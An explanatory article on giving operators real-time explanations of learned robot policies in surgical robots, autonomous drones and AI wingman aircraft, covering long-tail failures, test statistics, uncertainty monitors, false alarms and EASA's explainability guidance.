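# Real-time explanation in safety-critical human-robot systems: surgery, drones and AI wingmen

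## Robots that act on learned decisions under human supervision

Real-time explanation in robotics means telling a robot's supervisor why the robot is acting as it is, early enough for the supervisor to intervene. It matters most where a robot's mistake can injure or kill within seconds. It has become pressing because engineers increasingly train neural networks on data to control robots instead of writing rules, and a trained network does not come with reasons that a supervisor can look up.

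The main examples are surgical robots, drones that navigate themselves, and AI wingmen, which are uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with a crewed one and carry out its pilot's instructions with some autonomy. In each case, an operator (the surgeon, drone pilot or fighter pilot) supervises the robot while it acts and can intervene by stopping it, correcting it or taking over. The technology is at different stages in the three settings, and in two of them nobody yet relies on it outside tests and experiments.

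### Neural networks and policies

A neural network is made of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units are arranged in layers, each working on the output of the one before, and a network with many layers is called "deep". A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

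Roboticists use the word policy for a learned function that takes a robot's sensor readings and outputs its next action. *Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways of training one. In learning from demonstration, an expert performs the task while sensors record it, and training adjusts the policy to follow the expert's movements more closely. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they go well. This usually happens in a computer simulation, because a real robot would break long before it learned the task. Demonstrations take up experts' time, while a policy trained in simulation may perform poorly in the real world because the simulation never matches it exactly.

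Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a surgical policy on a surgeon's recorded hand movements. The policy takes in the image from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) and the angle and depth of each instrument, then outputs the next short run of movements for two robot arms. The part that processes images has 85.7 million weights. Surgical training adjusted only 7.1 million of those, and the rest came unchanged from a general-purpose vision network.

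Engineers can print out every one of these weights, but they cannot read the reason for an action from the printout. A hand-written rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than five metres" makes the reason for braking clear. Even a tiny network with two inputs, distance and speed, would be fairly legible, since a large weight on distance would show that distance matters. But a colour image of 320 by 192 pixels, the size this policy uses, consists of 184,320 numbers, and after a layer or two the network is multiplying combinations of earlier combinations, which nobody has named. Something like "the edge of the appendix", if the network represents it at all, will typically be spread across many units that also help represent other things. Reading the vision weights at one per second would take about two years and nine months. Someone who did so would know the arithmetic but still couldn't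 say whether the robot closed its jaws because there was tissue between them or because of some incidental feature of the picture.

Training doesn't help with this, because it compares the policy's actions with the surgeon's, not the reasons behind them. Two policies can copy a surgeon equally well even if one relies on a sound cue and the other on an accidental one. Yee and colleagues deliberately withheld from their policy the reading of how far the instrument's jaws were open. A policy with that reading learns to keep closing the jaws because they are already closed, which predicts the next moment of a recording well but is a bad reason to close a surgical instrument.

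### Surgery

Most robotic surgery today involves no policy of this kind. The surgeon makes the decisions, so there is no machine decision to explain. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with the da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive, according to company figures that Yee and colleagues cite. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how the surgeon sits at a console and controls the camera and instruments throughout.

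Learned policies for surgery remain in the laboratory. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. In about 70% of them the robot steered the endoscope, and in the rest it handled tools, for example to hold tissue taut or suck away blood. Researchers ran 62% of the evaluations on phantoms (artificial models of anatomy), and the rest were divided evenly between simulation and tissue outside a living body.

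Newer systems attempt more ambitious tasks, though usually not on living subjects. In a suturing trial in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm took over the assistant's job of grabbing, pulling and releasing the thread at every stitch, and completed 92% of the stitches. In *SurgVIL* (2026), a research version of the da Vinci lifted a needle from pig liver and from chicken breast with fake blood on it, and cut tissue on gallbladders outside the body. SRT-H has carried out the main steps of a gallbladder removal on eight such organs, and a policy from Yee and colleagues removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. In these experiments, the policy selects each small movement, typically several times a second, while a person watches.

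Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as being at an early stage, with the advanced demonstrations limited to animals and excised tissue. There is therefore almost no direct evidence yet on how surgeons supervise a learned policy operating on a patient, and claims about it extrapolate from laboratory work or other fields.

### Drone navigation

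A drone flying among trees or buildings has to turn camera images into steering. Some designers use a network only to estimate distances and leave a conventional planning program to pick a path through the free space. Others train a single policy that goes straight from images to flight commands. This choice affects how easily a person can find out why the drone acted as it did. A drone with a separate planner produces a map of distances, which a person can check and notice, for example, that a power line is missing. A single policy need not produce any intermediate output that a person would recognise.

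Billard and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has had notable success with flying robots, but that it also faces difficulties specific to aircraft. A drone can see the same scene from very different heights and tilts, so its training images must cover far more views than a car's. Gathering experience by letting real aircraft fail would endanger people. For physical robots in general, the researchers favour combining learning with control methods that have mathematical guarantees, rather than training a network from scratch and trusting the result.

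Unlike in surgery, the operator of a drone typically sets a destination or search area and the software selects the path. The operator then watches a video feed or a map and can order the drone to hover, turn back or land, or can fly it by hand. A drone flying at ten metres a second would reach a branch two seconds after its camera first detected it at twenty metres. One person may also be watching several aircraft. With five drones and attention evenly divided, each flies unwatched for four-fifths of the time, and an operator who turns to one in trouble has to work out what it was doing before deciding how to respond. Multi-rotor drones can usually stop in mid-air while the operator thinks, which is a large advantage over fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop.

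### AI wingmen

The US Air Force calls its wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The prototypes' names begin with an extra Y, as in YFQ-44A. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run, according to its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

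The Air Force is buying the flying software separately from the aircraft. Six companies are in the supplier pool, three of them already have production options, and the Air Force plans to select a main supplier by summer 2027. A common government-owned architecture lets the Air Force move software between aircraft types and update it often. This is sensible procurement, but pilots may find that a wingman they have learned to anticipate behaves differently after an update. It is unclear from the announcement how much of the software consists of trained networks and how much consists of rules that engineers wrote.

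Flight tests advanced quickly in 2026. In February, an F-22 pilot directed an older drone, the MQ-20, standing in for a wingman. The pilot ordered it to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a real wingman for the first time, giving "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software then flew the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside the wingmen that summer but had not controlled them, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November several wingmen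 had flown in formation under Shield AI's software and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

In the October test, the pilot decided what the wingman should do and left the software to work out how to do it. The pilot cannot follow the software's decisions in much detail, because a jet at 250 metres a second covers a kilometre in four seconds and a wingman may be too far away to see. The pilot is also flying a fighter and may eventually have three to eight wingmen to direct, judging by the ratios Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. The article's title gives one general's view of the likely workload.

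None of these aircraft is in service yet. As of early December 2026, the Air Force expected the first around the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032, Trevithick writes. In Europe, Boeing says its wingman could serve the German air force by 2029, and Airbus expects its own in the 2030s (Rugamer and Plucinska, 2026, *As Europe rearms, 'wingman' aircraft take center stage*).

In a related programme, the US Air Force and DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, have fitted a group of ordinary F-16 fighters with equipment that lets an AI agent fly them. In tests that DARPA (2026) announced in July, a pilot in the cockpit monitored the agent and could use a switch to change between AI and human control. DARPA intends to use these jets to develop AI for teams of uncrewed aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was then running the programme, said that "many hard questions remain"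 about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and armed forces classify human supervision of robots by what the robot does when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the robot waits for approval before it acts, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts without asking first while a person watches and can override it.

The AI-flown F-16 has what DARPA calls a human on the loop. The agent keeps flying unless the pilot flips a switch. Supervision is fairly easy here because the pilot sits inside the aircraft, feels it move and has only one to watch. A pilot directing distant wingmen will have none of those advantages.

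Clear examples of a human in the loop are harder to find among learned policies, but the rabbit operations come close. The surgeon pressed a key to move the robot on to the next phase, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. Within a phase, the policy moved the robot without the surgeon's approval, but the surgeon could take back control at any moment, which is supervision on the loop. Mixtures like this will probably be common, so it makes more sense to apply the two labels to particular decisions than to whole machines.

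Requiring human approval works only when the robot can wait safely. A robot arm holding tissue or a hovering drone can often pause for a few seconds, but an aircraft in a dogfight cannot. For many of the aircraft's decisions, a person can supervise only "on the loop", which means they have to notice a mistake without being prompted.

### The argument for explaining in real time

Billard and colleagues write that explainability in robot control is "not optional" because it builds trust, prevents misuse and helps to assign responsibility after an accident. These are good reasons for having explanations, but they don't establish when an explanation is needed. An investigator assigning responsibility, for example, can use one that arrives a week later. A more specific argument, common in robotics and AI ethics, concludes that a robot that can do serious harm should give its operator usable reasons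 while it is acting. The argument has four claims and needs all of them to support that conclusion.

1. **Rare failures will occur.** However long engineers test a learned policy, it will sometimes meet a situation that its training did not prepare it for, and handle it badly.
2. **A person must be able to intervene.** When that happens in a task that can injure or kill, somebody has to be able to stop the robot, correct it or take over. This is the ethical step, and an opponent could reply that an automatic safeguard would do the job better.
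3. **Intervening well takes understanding.** An operator who sees only the robot's movements may not be able to tell a mistake from an unusual but sound action, and so may halt the good one or let the bad one run. This is a claim about people, and experiments can test it.
4. **The understanding must arrive in time.** An explanation that comes after the last moment at which stepping in would have prevented the harm is of no use to the patient on the table, or to whoever is underneath the drone.

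## Rare failures and why testing does not remove them

Engineers find a policy's failures mainly by running it, so testing will probably miss a situation that comes up once in a million runs. The argument for real-time explanation depends on there being a great many such situations, since a handful would be little cause for worry. If there are many, even a well-tested robot will sometimes do something its makers never saw it do.

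### What the long tail is

The long tail consists of many situations that are each rare but together account for a large share of failures. Suppose we sort everything a robot might meet into kinds of situation. In one run, such as an operation or a flight, a given kind occurs with probability p, and the policy then fails with probability f. If different kinds seldom occur in the same run, the failure rate per run is roughly the sum of p × f over all the kinds. A test of n runs will probably miss any kind with p well below 1/n, and these kinds form the tail. A robot has a long-tail problem when they make up a large part of the sum.

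Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that engineers constantly discussed the "long-tail challenge" although nobody had defined it. They attributed the problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and the huge number of ways a scene can vary, and they expected the same trouble in medicine and aerospace. Each feature that can be present or absent doubles the number of possible scenes, so twenty such features in surgery (smoke, blood on the lens, scar tissue, an oddly placed artery) give just over a million combinations.

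Many of these combinations involve only ordinary things. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a driverless car should wait for the person to cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of these two arrangements for a network to learn the difference.

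An ordinary error rate doesn't show whether a robot has a long tail of different rare failures. A surgical policy that fails in 1% of operations might always fail because of the same badly lit angle, which engineers could probably fix, or it might fail for a new reason each time.

A long tail also differs from distribution shift, in which the training data come from different conditions than those the robot works in. A drone policy trained in fair weather and flown in rain suffers from shift, because the engineers left out a common condition. Tail events can be missing even from data that represent the world fairly. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots: an accurate record of a million tickets will probably not include one. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) makes the same distinction in statistical terms. Training examples may come from the wrong probability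 distribution, or from the right one but with none from its very improbable regions. A season of rainy flights would largely fix the drone's problem with rain, but more ordinary flying adds tail events only as fast as they happen.

A tail failure can happen while the robot is within its operational design domain, the stated conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. If a drone's domain is daylight and light wind, software can use a clock to detect that a night flight is outside it. But the drone may still hit a kite string at noon in light wind, when it is within its domain.

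### Repairing failures one at a time

Suppose a policy faces 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each with a probability of one in a million per run, and fails in all of them. Its failure rate is 10,000 × 0.000001, or about 1%. Engineers run it 10,000 times, see about 100 failures and repair every one perfectly. Nearly all of those failures are of different kinds, so the repairs cover about 100 of the 10,000 kinds. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.99%.

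Another policy might have the same failure rate but only 100 kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in 10,000. A kind of failure with probability p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of not appearing in n runs, so we can calculate how much of each policy's failure rate remains after testing.

| Test runs, repairing every failure seen | 100 kinds, each 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 kinds, each 1 in 1,000,000 |
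|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.99% |
| 30,000 | 0.05% | 0.97% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.37% |

The pattern of failures suggests which of these situations the engineers are in. If the same failures keep recurring, the list is probably short, but if nearly every failure is new, most kinds have not appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate gives the rough chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. With about 100 one-off failures in 10,000 runs, that chance is about 1%, which is the failure rate the engineers started with.

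The example is a smaller version of one by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman imagined engineers testing a car for a billion miles, during which it meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers see only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post summarising the idea, concludes that fixing failures as they turn up in driving may never make a car acceptably safe, and that the car also needs a way to detect when it is facing a surprise.

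This shows what would follow from a heavy tail, but not that the tail is heavy. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the 2018 slides. The 2026 essay is more confident. It points out that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and concluded that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. That is decent evidence about city driving. It is uncertain how far it applies to surgery, because an operating theatre is more controlled than a street, but bodies vary a great deal.

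The essay adds that a repair may not work, which the arithmetic does not account for. An engineer can change the faulty line in a hand-written program, but with a policy trained end to end, the engineer has to find training data that will change the behaviour. Koopman suspects that unwanted behaviour can be hard to remove this way, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

### How many clean runs it takes

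A different problem arises when testing turns up no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no failures in n runs, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in n runs.

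So to rule out more than one serious failure in 10,000 operations, a surgical policy needs about 30,000 operations without one. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000. Surgeons perform 30,000 da Vinci procedures roughly every three and a half days, so the number is not absurd for a product in wide use. It is far out of reach for a policy that has never operated on a patient. SRT-H's clean record on eight excised gallbladders is compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. (For so few runs the exact formula is needed, as 3/n overstates the bound.)

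*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this kind of calculation famous. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is no higher than the human rate, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were safer than human drivers, the measurement would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

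Larger fleets accumulate miles faster, which is why fleet data have become much more informative than they were in 2016. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But Koopman (2025) objected in the same discussion that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates the miles driven before it. The same problem would apply to a wingman whose software the Air Force updates often. Its failure-free flights under last month's version count only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way.

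Another participant, a reliability researcher, thought the calculation unrealistic for a different reason. It treats the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Nobody would build a car knowing so little about it, the researcher wrote, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from design and analysis. The required mileage therefore depends partly on what they believed beforehand. This seems a fair criticism, though it helps less with a neural network than with a braking system, because engineers have less to go on before the tests begin.

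On Koopman's argument, a heavy tail would mean that failures remain after testing. The rule of three supports only the weaker conclusion that a test record with no failures cannot show that none remain, but this holds whether or not the tail is heavy. The weaker conclusion may be enough for deciding whether someone should stand ready to intervene.

### Ways to shorten the tail

Engineers can stage rare events on a test course or simulate them by the million. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes an efficient way to simulate them. The researchers give each simulated drive a continuous safety score and estimate the probability that the score falls below a threshold, given a statistical model of normal traffic. They don't try to prove that a car always behaves correctly, because "correctly" is hard even to define. For example, it is unclear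 whether a car would be wrong to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck if nobody else were in danger.

If simulations were sampled at random from normal traffic, nearly all of them would show uneventful driving. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often and weights the results to correct for this. If the simulator produces a sudden swerve 1,000 times as often as it happens in reality, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still correct on average, and it needs fewer runs. In a highway scenario, the method was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling.

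This gain answers, in principle, the complaint that 30,000 clean runs are impractical, but the result is only as good as the model of normal traffic. A situation missing from the simulator has zero probability there, however often the simulation runs. Koopman makes the same objection to simulation and test courses in 2018 slides, writing that each "only tests things you have thought of". Real fleets do encounter situations nobody thought of, and these provide new scenarios for the simulator, so the methods work better together.

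Engineers can also narrow the operational design domain. A surgical policy restricted to one step of one operation, on patients whose scans show ordinary anatomy, will encounter fewer kinds of unexpected situations than an unrestricted one. For surgery, this may well be the most effective measure, although it gives up some of the usefulness that made autonomy attractive.

Together these methods can probably cut the number of rare failures a good deal, so the table's right-hand column is too pessimistic for an organisation that learns from its failures in groups instead of one by one. If a repair for one kind of reflection on wet tissue also fixes 200 similar kinds, the failure rate falls much faster. Nobody can predict how far repairs will generalise.

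### Failures on record

Learned policies do not yet operate on patients, so the surgical record covers AI that informs the surgeon. Reuters investigated such devices in a February 2026 report, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. The manufacturer announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. In roughly the three years before that, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

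Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, replied that there is "no credible evidence" of any causal connection between the AI and the injuries. The FDA cautions that its reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice, and cannot by themselves establish blame.

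Reports rose from 8 to 100, but nobody can tell whether the rate went up without knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change. One of the lawsuits also alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The company denies the suit's allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. If the accuracy claim were true, the problem would be a high error rate rather than rare failures.

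The wider figures have similar limits. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Reuters counted 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's AI list, but only 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. Medtronic concluded that its heart monitors had missed an abnormal rhythm in just one of 16 reported cases. The early recalls do suggest that testing before authorisation missed some problems, which is not very surprising, as FDA rules do not require most AI devices to be tested on patients.

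Documented failures of learned navigation in drones are harder to find. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its design with a search drone that finds a possible victim in snow and gives the sighting a confidence of only 0.43, partly because its training images contained no snow. The paper's example of a real failure is a car, the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software detected the woman six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. She was wearing dark clothes and pushing a bicycle without side reflectors on an unlit stretch of road. The crash is a good example of a system mishandling a combination of conditions that are each ordinary on their own.

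An AI wingman prototype, a YFQ-42, crashed in April 2026. The president of General Atomics, which makes the aircraft, traced the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An autopilot can consist entirely of hand-written control software, so the crash shows that new flight software can fail but does not yet show that a learned policy failed. The aircraft type has since returned to flight, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that one had fired a missile at a digital target.

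Driverless cars have a far longer record than any of these machines. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

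Construction closures are not one-in-a-million events, and Waymo knew about the problem. In May it had paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars respond to construction zones, and the department noted that the Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The case is therefore weak evidence for a tail of situations nobody has seen, and better evidence for Koopman's other worry, that repairs to a learned system may not hold.

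In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...". This record is compatible with the ban. The construction-zone incidents caused no injuries, so an injury-crash figure would not include them. And at the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers covering 270 million miles would cause about 200 reported injuries but only about three deaths, which is plenty of data for comparing injuries but very little for comparing deaths.

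### Whether a robot can detect its own rare failures

If rare failures will happen anyway, the robot might at least alert someone when one is coming. A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the system's inputs, outputs or uncertainty and raises an alarm or triggers a safe action. When there are only milliseconds to act, only an automatic stop can work, but a robot holding tissue can often wait for a person.

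The simplest thing to monitor is the confidence score that many networks produce with their answers, but it is least reliable for inputs unlike the training data, where it matters most. A network that distinguishes bile ducts from arteries in effect draws a boundary through the space of possible images and gives low confidence to images near it. This makes sense where there were many training images on both sides. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that in a region with no training images, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the learning method, so distance from it means very little. An image unlike anything in training can be far from the boundary and get a score of 0.99. They recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features, whatever the score.

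An ensemble gets round this by comparing several networks:

1. Engineers train, say, five copies of the policy on the same data, starting each from different random weights.
2. During the task, all five receive the same camera image and each proposes a movement.
3. The robot's planned movement is the average of the five.
4. The monitor measures how far the proposals are from that average. If they disagree too much, it calls the operator.

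Suppose the five copies propose moving an instrument by 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 millimetres. The average is 4 millimetres and the variance (the average squared distance from it) is 0.004. If they propose 1, 9, 4, −2 and 8 millimetres, the average is still 4, but the variance is 17.2. Training pushes the copies towards the same answer only where there are data, so disagreement is a sign that the situation is unlike those in the training data. This sign can miss errors, because five networks with the same design and the same data can all make the same mistake.

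Monte Carlo dropout is a version of this method that takes less computation to train because it uses only one network. The software runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how closely the input resembles the training data. Abraham and colleagues propose labelling a drone's training images by features such as weather, light and terrain, and estimating how well the vision network performs under each combination. In flight, other networks would label the live video in the same way. A drone over a snowy riverbank could then detect that its training data contained few such scenes, and request its operator's input before acting on the video. They had not yet built the full system, and it can detect differences only in features that somebody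 thought to label.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested these ideas on a research version of the da Vinci. Given a piece of tissue and a target shape, their policy moves the tissue until it matches the target. They trained it entirely in simulation, on a soft box. On chicken muscle with a good grasping point and a simple target, an ensemble of five copies succeeded in all 20 trials. Given a poor grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a target that needed several movements in sequence, the ensemble failed in 14 of 15 trials. Monte Carlo dropout disturbed the policy so much that it failed all ten of its easy trials.

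The change in disagreement among the five copies after the first movement predicted failure better than the amount of disagreement, which was a poor predictor. Disagreement tended to drop sharply in successful trials and less in failures. The researchers used 30 trials to set an alarm threshold on this change, then ran 40 new ones, half on chicken and half on beef. When the alarm went off, a person took over and finished the task by remote control.

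Without help, the policy would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials, or 52.5%. The alarm based on the instrument's position caught 19 of these and missed two, which brought the failure rate down to 5%. It also went off in four of the 19 trials that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 21.1%. Adding a second alarm based on the instrument's rotation reduced the misses to one but raised the false alarms to nine. In ten more trials with two robot arms, the position alarm went off seven times, but help was needed only once.

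This result is encouraging, particularly because the alarm came after a single movement, while there was still time to take over. But there were only 21 failures to catch, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The researchers also chose many of the difficult cases from categories they already knew to be difficult, so the trials are weaker evidence of how the alarm would perform in situations nobody anticipated.

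### False alarms

More than half of the trials in that experiment were heading for failure. In real use, dangerous events would be much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor detects 99% of dangerous decisions while giving a false alarm on only 1% of safe ones. Over 10,000 decisions there will be on average:

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms
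- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

There are about 100 false alarms for every true one, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. A surgical policy that makes five decisions a second makes 10,000 in about 33 minutes. In that time it would set off about 100 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds, which is so often that a surgeon would switch the alarm off.

The monitor in this example is better than anything Thompson and colleagues achieved. In their trials, about 83% of the position alarms were correct, but only because failures were common. With the same error rates but only one dangerous event in 10,000, there would be more than 2,000 false alarms for each true one.

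Raising the alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Thompson and colleagues consider the total harm from both, because a false alarm can also cause a failure by drawing a surgeon's attention away from another patient or robot. Missed failures carry a hidden risk because people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias).

Engineers can also require an alarm to persist for several decisions in a row before it reaches the operator. This removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and whatever caused the first false alarm is probably still in view. With independent false alarms, requiring three in a row would cut the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million. Waiting for three decisions also delays the alarm by about half a second. In surgery, a monitor may have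 little to learn from. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that adverse events occur in about 2% of operations, take up only a small part of the video and have no consistent appearance.

For the foreseeable future, operators who rely on such a monitor will get many false alarms and a few important ones. An alarm without an explanation gives them no way to tell the two apart.

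## What counts as an explanation for an operator

A surgeon who hears a robot's alarm needs more information to decide whether to stop the robot, but not every fact about the robot will help. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. An explanation is the information this capability delivers on a particular occasion. The paper is guidance, not law.

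### The parts of EASA's definition

Information is understandable if the operator perceives it correctly and can make sense of it during the task. "Ensemble variance 17.2" would mean something to the engineer who built a runtime monitor, but "this tissue is unlike the training examples" would be more useful to a surgeon. The plainer message is a little less accurate, because the outputs of the ensemble's networks can differ for other reasons.

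EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the system's action is appropriate. Relevance is probably the most important requirement for someone deciding whether to intervene, and it excludes many true statements. For example, the number of weights in a surgical policy is a fact about how the policy produces its results, but it won't help a surgeon decide whether to stop a cut.

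The paper covers reliability in the least depth. It says in one sentence that developers should ensure each explanation is valid, without suggesting how, but spends several paragraphs each on detail and timing. This is a serious gap, because a false explanation does more harm if it is clear and well timed than if it is muddled.

The right level of detail depends on the operator's expertise and the urgency of the situation. Reading takes attention away from the task, so EASA recommends short explanations when time is critical and fuller ones when the workload is low. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found some support for this. They showed people recordings of search missions in which two drones changed their behaviour at about the same time. Of those who saw a short message beside each drone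 on the map, 64% understood both changes, against 48% of those who saw a fuller explanation. Each recording had only about 16 viewers on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the viewers' most common complaint was that things were happening too fast, which also suggests that explanations should be short when time is critical.

EASA adds that operators who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may ask for more. This may well be how people behave, but designing explanations around it would be risky, because an operator who trusted a faulty robot too much would get the least information to help them discover the fault.

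Some explanation can take place before the task, in training, where operators learn how the system works. They later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. During the task, EASA wants the information to come before any action that affects the operation. For example, a crew should know that the software is about to lower the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. However, the paper describes time-critical situations in which explaining in real time would not help, so the explanation should come afterwards.

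A committee of the US National Academies took a similar view in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It thought that explanations in fast-moving military operations would mainly improve people's understanding for future operations, while decisions in the moment would depend on a display of what the system is doing. This counts against the argument that operators need reasons in real time. The argument is stronger where the robot can wait, as a hovering drone can, or where a few words are enough.

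### What other people need to know

EASA expects four groups to need explanations: operators, the engineers who develop a system, the authorities who certify it, and the maintenance staff and safety investigators who analyse what it did. EASA calls explainability for operators "operational explainability" and treats the rest as development and post-operational explainability.

Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder is about to clip the main bile duct, which the patient needs, instead of the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder. The developers will want to know which features of the image led to the error and whether the training data were skewed, so that they can retrain the policy. A certifier will ask how the policy behaves across its whole operational design domain. An investigator needs the order of events, so EASA asks for a recording that lets someone reconstruct the system's inputs,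 outputs and interactions with the operator. The surgeon only needs to know that the robot has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, but needs to know it before the clip closes.

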